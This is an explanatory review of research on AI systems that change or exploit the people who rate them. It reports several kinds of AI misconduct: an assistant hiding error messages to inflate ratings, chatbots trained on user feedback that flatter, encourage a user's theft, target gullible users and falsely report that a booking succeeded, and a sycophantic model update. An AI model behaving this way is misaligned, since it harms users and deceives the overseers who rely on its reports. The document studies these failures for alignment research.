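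Carroll and colleagues connect this objective with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so anything in the answer that sways them can raise its score. This connection is strongest if each word counts as a step and the rater's opinion forms while reading. If each whole reply counts as a step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward.

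Judging in hindsight works better for clickbait. A disillusioned user gives clickbait a low score at the end, so a system trained on final reward serves news.

Under the initial reward objective, a system cannot gain by changing what a person wants, because it is judged by scores recorded before the change. But this objective leads to reward lock-in if Bob starts out influenced, and to the writer's curse in Derek's case.

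### The person who would have existed without the system

Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid lock-in by judging each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. If Bob starts out influenced, he would return to his natural state after one step if the system did nothing. The system therefore shows him the content once, to satisfy influenced Bob, and then stops.

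This works only if the system keeps the original baseline. If it recalculates the natural evolution at every step, it starts each time from a Bob who is already influenced, so it shows him the content again and keeps him influenced. Carroll and colleagues' results show this behaviour in systems that replan. A designer using this objective therefore has to specify when the imagined history without the system began.

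The objective does not help Derek either. Left alone, he would stay ambitious and never become a poet, so the objective scores every step by his ambitious preferences, and the system pushes him into a life he will dislike. More generally, the objective does not reward helping someone reach a better view than they would have reached on their own.

Constrained real-time reward rules out influence, then maximizes the scores the person gives at the time. It is the only objective of the seven that never leads to behaviour Carroll and colleagues mark as undesirable in their five main examples. But the policy they list for it in all five is the default action, so Diana's trainer never nudges her.

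*Constructive Alignment* points out that schools try to cultivate fairness and tolerance, and public health services try to weaken the desire to smoke. A rule against changing people would bar an AI system from helping with either.

### Short horizons and privileged judges

Myopic reward removes the incentive to change someone to get later reward. But a system that looks only one step ahead may still learn long-term strategies if the score for that step covers a long period. In 2016, YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the user would keep watching during the session, which depended on what the system would recommend next.

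If developers repeatedly retrain such a recommender on data from its own use, each round it learns what its latest policy leads to, then picks the videos with the highest predicted totals. Carroll and colleagues show that this is equivalent to policy improvement, a standard way of solving long-horizon problems. If its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one designed to plan ahead. Real recommenders work in changing conditions with imperfect predictions, so it is not yet known how closely they follow this pattern.

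Privileged reward is the most direct approach, because designers name the judge they trust. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. It aims at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, from 1952, is similar but has to know everything. No real person could reach either state to give feedback, so a system would have to guess what such a person would say.

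Even a well-chosen judge can lead to bad results. If designers give priority to Derek's ambition because it is his deepest commitment, the system makes him unhappy for as long as it runs. To avoid this, they would need a judge who had already weighed his ambition against his later unhappiness, but to choose that judge they would have to answer the question they started with.

Developers may use a privileged judge without meaning to. They often pool feedback from many people in different moods, and a system that cannot tell those moods apart learns a mixture of them, with conflicting views balanced in a way nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues compare the result to a privileged reward function that may match no cognitive state anyone could be in.

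### How philosophers weigh changing selves

Philosophers have mostly asked a related question about people choosing for themselves. One of two answers Parfit discusses is the present-aim theory, which says a person should act on their present aims and give no special weight to later ones. On this theory, natural Bob should avoid the content and influenced Bob should seek it out. Carroll and colleagues compare the theory to initial reward, perhaps with the reward read again at each step.

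On the self-interest theory, a person should do what will be best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they want now. Applying this to Bob requires first deciding what is good for him. Conversion may be good for him if his good is the total of his satisfied desires, but it probably isn't if his good requires true beliefs. Parfit also doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular moment.

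The philosopher L. A. Paul studies transformative experiences, which include choices that change what a person values, such as becoming a parent. Carroll and colleagues summarize her as arguing that choices that change the self have no rational basis. On that view, Bob cannot decide whether to be converted if all he does is compare his scores before and after, and how much he will like it does not justify the system in converting him.

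Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry about nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person would judge themselves better off afterwards. The influence on Bob would easily pass this test, but only because it changed his values.

Richard Pettigrew thinks the selves can be weighed against each other. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. Each self has a local utility for an outcome, which measures how much that self values the whole course of events. The self making the decision should act on a weighted average, the global utility:

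global utility of an outcome = the sum over selves i of α_i × U_i(outcome)

The weights α_i add up to 1. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives two examples in which someone is deciding whether to adopt a child, with a weight of 3/4 on the present self and 1/4 on the future self.

| | Value of staying child-free | Value of parenthood now | Value of parenthood once a parent | Global utility of parenthood |
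|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 12 | 99 |

The happy parent has reason to adopt because 38 is more than 12, even though they would currently prefer not to. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood now and would still prefer it after adopting, but they have reason not to adopt because it would lower the value they put on both parenthood and being child-free. Counting preferences would not show this drop.

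Pettigrew's test for a nudge is that the person's global utilities must favour it both before and after. To apply it to Bob, take his scores per step as his local utilities. If the system leaves him alone, he stays natural and the outcome is worth 10. If it converts him, and natural Bob gives weight w to his present self and the rest to his influenced self, the outcome is worth

−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w.

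With Pettigrew's weight of 3/4, the conversion is worth −50 and fails the test, even though influenced Bob would approve of it afterwards. But it passes the first half of the test whenever w is below 0.45. If natural Bob gives equal weight to each of his selves over ten steps, w is 0.1 and the conversion is worth 80, which is also the average real-time reward for showing him the content ten times. In Bob's case, treating all his selves equally gives the same answer as real-time reward.

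The value of conversion therefore depends mostly on the weights. Pettigrew thinks a person normally owes each of their selves some weight, but owes none to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. If natural Bob thinks the conspiracy theory is hateful, he can ignore influenced Bob, and conversion is worth −100, but if he thinks it is merely silly, he cannot dismiss influenced Bob so easily.

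What a person used to want can also count. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who spent years preparing for a career in music before her interests switched to physics. Her earlier sacrifices helped her win a university place, and he argues that she owes it to the selves who made them to give their wishes some weight. Influenced Bob might owe something to natural Bob, whose savings and friendships he still enjoys.

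Pettigrew also discusses a case from Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin in which Bill, a lifelong atheist, wants a priest on his deathbed. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values have not changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. He thinks it is at least permissible for Brenda to call a priest, because her values really have changed.

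Converting Bob and tempting him call for different responses. But a recommender records only clicks, which could look the same in both cases, and both would be changes in reward under Carroll and colleagues' working definition.

### Can a system use Pettigrew's weights?

A system would first have to find out what the weights are. Pettigrew suggests looking at what the person says, their past choices and how similar people choose. But often the person has never set any weights. He would then allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that the person would set weights favouring it both before and after the nudge.

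He gives a further reason for caution when someone's weights are unset. He worries about a government, or another actor with great power over a person's life, shaping what that person values. A company whose recommender serves millions of people might be such an actor. Outside influence alone does not make a nudge wrong, because nobody forms their goals entirely on their own.

The weighted average can also depend on how much detail someone uses to describe the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child called Sophie has a global utility of 2 when the outcome is simply becoming her parent. It falls to 0 when the outcomes distinguish an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, because the parent's values shift as they learn which she is. Not adopting is worth 1 either way, so the extra detail reverses the decision. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to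 cover everything any of the person's selves will ever care about. This standard is demanding for an AI system, which would have to anticipate what people will care about after it has influenced them.

Carroll and colleagues see Pettigrew's account as a significant step forward but raise two problems. First, if the system reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights may produce inconsistent plans. Second, natural Bob's score for the content may already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later, so applying a separate weight to that later self could count the same consideration twice.

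### Are the examples too contrived?

Someone could object that the case against these objectives depends on invented people and on payoffs chosen to make the objectives fail. With different payoffs, an AI optimizing real-time reward would leave Bob alone, and one optimizing initial reward would not push Derek into poetry.

Carroll and colleagues reply that one failure is enough to show that an objective is not safe in general. They also argue that the simple examples make the problem look easier than it is, because in them the system knows exactly how the person would judge everything in every cognitive state. If the choice of judge is still unclear with perfect information, better measurement alone will not settle it.

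Carroll and colleagues added a less abstract example, based on *Overcooked*, at a reviewer's suggestion. Under real-time reward, a robot could block the plates until a cook who prefers delivering soups gives up and starts handling onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a cook who has come to like onion work can collect up to two more bonus points per soup. The setting is more realistic, but Carroll and colleagues still wrote the rule for how the cook's tastes change.

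Their reply refutes the claim that one of these objectives is always safe, but it does not show how often each one fails. Under real-time reward, for instance, the AI leaves Derek and Charlie alone, so a designer whose users resemble them might reasonably choose it. The verdicts on the examples are also judgement calls, and Carroll and colleagues invite readers to disagree.

Designers of a narrow product may be able to rule out the cases where their chosen objective fails. A spelling tutor, for example, is unlikely to turn anyone into an unhappy poet. Choosing an objective for a general assistant is harder, because the same objective may have to serve both someone like Bob and someone like Diana.

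## Can anyone measure how far an AI has changed a person?

Several of the objectives above depend on facts about a person that designers may be unable to find out. To penalize a recommender for changing Bob, or to score it by the views he would have held without it, designers need to know what the recommender did, what Bob thinks now and what he would have thought otherwise. The formal examples include all of this information from the start. With a real user, the person giving feedback may have seen only part of what the system did. Designers also have to infer the user's present views from clicks or survey answers, and nobody ever observes the views the user would otherwise have held.

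### Judging a system from part of the record

Someone using a chatbot that searches the web sees its answer but usually not the pages behind it, and someone scrolling through a feed doesn't see the posts the recommender left out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened.

In their model, an evaluator sees observations, forms a belief about which course of events produced them, and judges by the average value of the possibilities. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s by the evaluator's own standards, and let G_obs(s) be the value it appears to have. The overestimation error is then max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error is max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Given enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF picks the policy with the highest average apparent value, G_obs.

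Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best to the evaluator with the one that is best. The first policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the second and looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but is worth less. For example, a PhD student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, which leaves the supervisor better informed but with no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults, unless the best policy looks equally good.

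In one of their examples, an assistant earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It gains 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages, but then it loses 6 points for a failure, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error.

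The table gives the average value of each policy in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a short log means a hidden failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
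|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. An open failure scores 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure is really worth −5, but the evaluator averages that with the 1 point for stopping early and scores it −2. The second case is overjustification. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping looks so suspicious that it tries an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it has nothing to hide.

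The evaluator in this model has fixed values and is wrong only about the facts. Bob's values can change as well, and designers cannot tell from his ratings alone whether he is wrong about the facts or his values have changed.

Designers might try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. When Lang and colleagues gave a learning system exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four test cases, but it still hid errors in the first case above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the system can learn only an average value for the two from the feedback. This ambiguity adds to the difficulty of separating a person's wishes from their mistakes.

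People can also see every message and still not notice that they are being misled or manipulated. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface labelled the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than the beliefs of people without the labels. Everyone in the experiment talked to the manipulative model, so the experiment measures the effect of the labels, not how far the model moved people's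 beliefs compared with no model.

### Estimating preferences from clicks

Suppose designers have a complete record of what a recommender showed people and what they clicked. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues use such records to estimate both what users want now and what they would want under a different recommender:

1. They collect the items that past recommenders offered to each user, along with the user's choices.
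2. They train a neural network to predict the user's next preferences from the record so far. The data contain no preferences to check against, so the network learns by checking whether its predictions, put through a formula for how people choose, make the user's next choice likely.
3. To try out a new recommender, they have it offer items to a simulated user, draw a choice from the model, add both to the record and repeat.

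The formula makes the probability of choosing an item proportional to

(the item's share of what is on offer) × exp(β × the item's value to the user),

where a higher β means more predictable choices. The third step provides the missing alternative history, because designers can run the same user forward under any recommender they like, including one they have never deployed.

Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts", changes in a person that they trust not to be particularly harmful, and penalize a recommender for departing from them. They do not claim to know which changes are good. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another, which they call natural, is the change the user would undergo with a recommender that picks items at random. Ideally they would ask how preferences would develop in someone who could take in all existing content and had full control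 over the process, but no data on such a person exist.

They measure distance from a safe shift by taking the items the user actually chose and comparing their value under the user's actual preferences with their value under the safe ones. The recommender's training then maximizes the sum, at each step, of

value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences.

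The experiments add the three terms with equal weight so that no single one determines the result. In the vocabulary of the 2024 paper on changing reward functions, the terms are real-time, initial and natural-shift reward.

### Testing the estimates on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, since nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Their choices were most predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences to one of those angles. The users also drifted by themselves towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. The network learned from 10,000 interaction records, each ten steps long.

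In the table, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, without the learned model.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
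| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement by gathering its users in one small region of the circle. What the users chose there was worth about nothing by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced the recommender's engagement by 30%, which a company might not accept.

The harder test used the learned model in place of the users. When the researchers tried the resulting recommenders on the simulated users, a penalized one trained entirely inside the model scored a total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized one. So the model was good enough to train with. It was less good for measurement, because it estimated the unpenalized recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Its estimates were close to right for the penalized recommenders but too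 high for the ones that changed people most. A safety check should not err in that direction, although the estimates still placed both penalized recommenders far ahead of both unpenalized ones.

The method also assumes that designers know roughly how preferences turn into choices. Carroll and colleagues found that a somewhat wrong formula did limited damage and predicted choices less well, which designers could notice. But a formula can fit the choices and still get the preferences wrong, as with any attempt to infer wishes from behaviour. Past recommenders must also have varied enough for the model to predict the effects of an unfamiliar one. Real preferences may change because people's beliefs about the world change. The simulation left this out, and learning it might take much more data.

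Random recommendations are also a poor stand-in for having no recommender. Someone without one might read a newspaper or talk to a neighbour rather than read random posts, and the click record contains no information about how that would have changed them.

### What controlled trials have found

A randomized trial uses other people to estimate what would have happened under a different system. Researchers assign participants to different systems at random, so the groups are alike on average beforehand, and any systematic difference afterwards is due to the assignment.

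The largest effects appear straight after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the UK how far they agreed with a political statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group also answered twice, but talked to a chatbot about something non-political in between. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

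| Shift in agreement relative to the control group | Straight after | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

In another of their experiments, an AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. This raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a control conversation. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

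Participants in such studies may give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show how much of the 11 points that disappeared was a real change of mind.

More of the effect remains at shorter follow-ups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compares a chatbot that argued for changes in moral judgments with a neutral one. The gap between their effects, on an index of movement in the intended direction, was 0.107 immediately afterwards and 0.128 two weeks later. The study had about 50 participants, so that small rise is weak evidence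 that the effect grows.

Most people who use a chatbot talk to it more than once, but *Talk2AI* (2026) points out that studies often measure attitudes just after a single exposure. It offers a dataset of repeated conversations over four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four language models, so the dataset is better suited to comparing models than to estimating the effect of using one at all.

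*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it act anywhere from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions. They became more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less, and the month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

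Developers who relied on ratings from a single conversation would have overestimated how much people would like the warm chatbot later. If researchers had asked only about enjoyment, they would have concluded that the chatbot's hold on people was weakening.

Trials of social media feeds find smaller effects despite longer exposure. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of the platform X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved attitudes on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They became, for example, 7.4 percentage points more likely to think badly of the Ukrainian president. Their party identification and their hostility to the other party did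 not detectably change, so whether the feed changed their politics depends on which of these outcomes a researcher measures.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to change people in a direction the researchers considered beneficial. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension used five alternative algorithms to reorder or replace posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The study had 9,386 participants, including a control group that saw the ordinary feeds. The alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably made the effect smaller, because participants still saw their usual feeds on their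 phones.

### An average does not describe one person

These trials identify average effects on the attitudes they measure, but an objective such as natural-shift reward depends on what a particular user would have come to think without the system. If Y(1) is a person's attitude after using the system and Y(0) is the attitude the same person would have had without it, the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers observe only one of the two values for each participant in a trial.

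Suppose that 50% of people who talk to an AI end up supporting a policy, compared with 40% of a control group. The AI may have won over 10% of people and put nobody off, or it may have won over 50% and put off the 40% who would otherwise have been supporters. The data fit both possibilities and everything in between. A recommender that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right could therefore pass as having left them alone if designers looked only at the average.

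Dividing people into groups narrows the possibilities. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that X's algorithm shifted the views of Republicans and independents but left those of Democrats largely unchanged, though they say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Even a very large trial would give only averages for smaller groups, and Bob, who is in many groups at once, may not be typical of any of them.

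Asking one person before and after doesn't solve the problem either, because the difference includes everything else that happened in between and the ordinary inconsistency of people's answers. If political ratings are nearly as unstable as the prompt ratings Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a 13-point shift in one person could easily be noise, even though an average shift of that size across thousands of people is unmistakable.

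A researcher could also have the same person use the system for a while and then go without it. This works for a headache pill that wears off by the next day, but not well for influence that lasts, because having used the system still affects the person during the period without it.

When Gauthier and colleagues moved people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, political attitudes did not detectably change. That result alone would be misleading evidence that the algorithm had no effect, because people who switched to the algorithm had started following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the study, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore left some of its influence in place, in the list of accounts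 they followed. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so unmeasured differences between them may explain part of the result.

### When there is no unexposed group

Both groups in a trial on one platform live in the same society, so an algorithm can affect even the people who don't use it. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X, the group given a chronological feed still read posts by people whose views and habits the algorithm may have shaped, since 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed when the study began. If an algorithm rewarded angry posts and writers became angrier in response, both groups would read those posts. Both might change, and the trial would find little or no difference between them.

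Stray and colleagues say their trial could not estimate what would happen if a platform changed the feed for all its users. They guess, reasonably, that the benefits would be larger, because less hostile users would share less hostile material and because writers, journalists and politicians would adapt to what the new feed promoted.

Comparing users with people who have never used the system is not much better. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of their participants, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Younger people and heavy users of AI in general were more likely to have done so. Those who had not used AI this way therefore differ on average from those who had, and many of them talk to people who have.

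Comparisons over time have the opposite weakness. They cover everyone exposed to the algorithm, but much else changes over the same period. Hostility between American parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year on the 100-point scale over roughly four decades. Twitter, now X, introduced its feed algorithm only in 2016, so most of that rise must have other causes, and there is no comparable country without the algorithm to show how much of the rest it explains.

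## Do trained language models exploit the people who rate them?

Controlled trials can measure how much an AI system influences people, but they don't show whether training on people's ratings teaches a system to influence them. A language model could earn better ratings in several ways, which cast doubt on different assumptions.

The simplest way for a model to exploit its raters is to tell them what they already like, for example by agreeing with someone who believes a conspiracy theory. That person's reward function stays the same, so a fix that removes the benefit of changing it does nothing. Decoupled approval assumes that raters approve most of whatever is best in the long run, and that assumption fails here.

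A model can also hide facts from the user. The user's values again stay the same, but the ratings now rest on a false belief about what happened, so the assumption that raters know what the system did no longer holds.

A model could also change what people like, as the recommender does with Bob. Current-reward-function optimization and path-specific objectives target the incentive to do this, which has the least evidence from real systems.

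### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the ratings of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated this loop:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, whose opening situations come from a pool of about 128,000.
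2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like the first group and less likely to give replies like the second.

KTO suits this kind of data because, unlike standard RLHF, it needs only a good or bad label for each reply.

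| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit the user wants to continue | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Action advice | The good time users have if they try something risky | Play down the risks so that more users try it |
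| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model almost always behaved well, though it gave some bad advice in the third setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

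In the therapy and political settings, the model told people what they already liked. Each conversation had only one reply, so a short horizon offered no protection. MONA has the same weakness.

When a model falsely claims to have booked a ticket, the user gives it a good rating because they can't see the tool's error message and don't yet know that there is no ticket. This is a case of hiding facts, like Lang and colleagues' example in which the evaluator can't see a suppressed installation error.

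Action advice is closer to Charlie's case. The chatbot's words affect what the user does, which affects the next rating, so the user's preferences and beliefs are not private in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Scoring each reply only by its own rating would remove the gain from influencing the next one.

### Finding two users in a hundred

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who reward harmful encouragement, and others who rate it badly. The chatbot also saw background notes that described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent.

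Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A made-up example shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose gameable users rate a harmful reply 9 and a safe one 4, while other users rate a harmful reply 2 and a safe one 8. If the chatbot cannot tell the two groups apart, harmful replies earn more on average only when more than about 55% of users are gameable. But if 2% of users are gameable and they all share a trait the chatbot can see, harmful replies to people with that trait earn more on average as long as fewer than about 1.7% of the other users have it.

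The chatbot can also learn to target users by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable. In one test, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target those who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because calling a user gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

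A limit on average harm would not rule this out. If the chatbot harmed every gameable user and nobody else, the average loss would be at most 2%, below the 5% target that Overman and Bayati used in one test.

### Why safety data and judges helped only partly

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. This may be because few of the examples resembled a conversation with a gameable user, so the chatbot could learn to behave well on them without changing how it treated those users.

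They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. These versions often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting.

In the therapy and political settings, the judges removed many of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the judges stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it instead learned to try to talk users out of wanting to book, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A user would eventually discover a missing ticket, but may never notice that the chatbot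 discouraged them from taking the trip.

Standard evaluations mostly missed the problem. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the behaviour, so these tests would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

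Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have settled the matter either. When Williams and colleagues gave one trained chatbot a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Simulated users and a small model

The study shows that this kind of training can produce exploitation, but not how often it would do so with real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that made users gameable and made the booking tool fail every time. They also arranged for risky choices to turn out well in the short term, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

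In three of the four settings, the simulated user was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the researchers were training. Some of what the chatbot learned may therefore exploit quirks of that model that people don't share. The targeting result makes the realism of the simulated users matter less, because it requires only that a few real users give similar ratings.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, but these are small models from 2024, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A stronger model might find exploitable users more easily, or its safety training might hold up better, and the experiments cannot show which.

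Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and others, published at about the same time, as evidence from people. The study found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. This supports the result about hiding facts, in a setting with lower stakes than therapy.

### What happened with real ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In training it, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which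 had been limiting sycophancy.

The warning signs resembled those in the simulation. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

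This is good evidence that a developer can make a model more sycophantic while its user metrics look healthy, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed the model's memory and training data. The company did not report results for a version without the new reward signal.

Researchers at Meta made such a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's messages users would give a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight on this prediction and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

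| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart, or Love reaction, at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the most weight on these reactions sometimes said goodbye at every turn, while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on Love reactions also sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but from a very low base, since only about one message in a thousand gets one.

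This experiment is relevant to fixes that freeze a person's preferences, because Han and colleagues trained the chatbot against a fixed model of past reactions. The chatbot could not raise its reward by changing anyone's taste, but it still exploited the ratings because a heart was an imperfect sign of a good reply. If a company kept collecting new hearts and retraining, the chatbot's effects on its users could also affect its reward.

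### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

People preferred flattery in most of the experiments, though how strongly depends on what they compared it with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of these, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

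| Effect of endorsement compared with criticism | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

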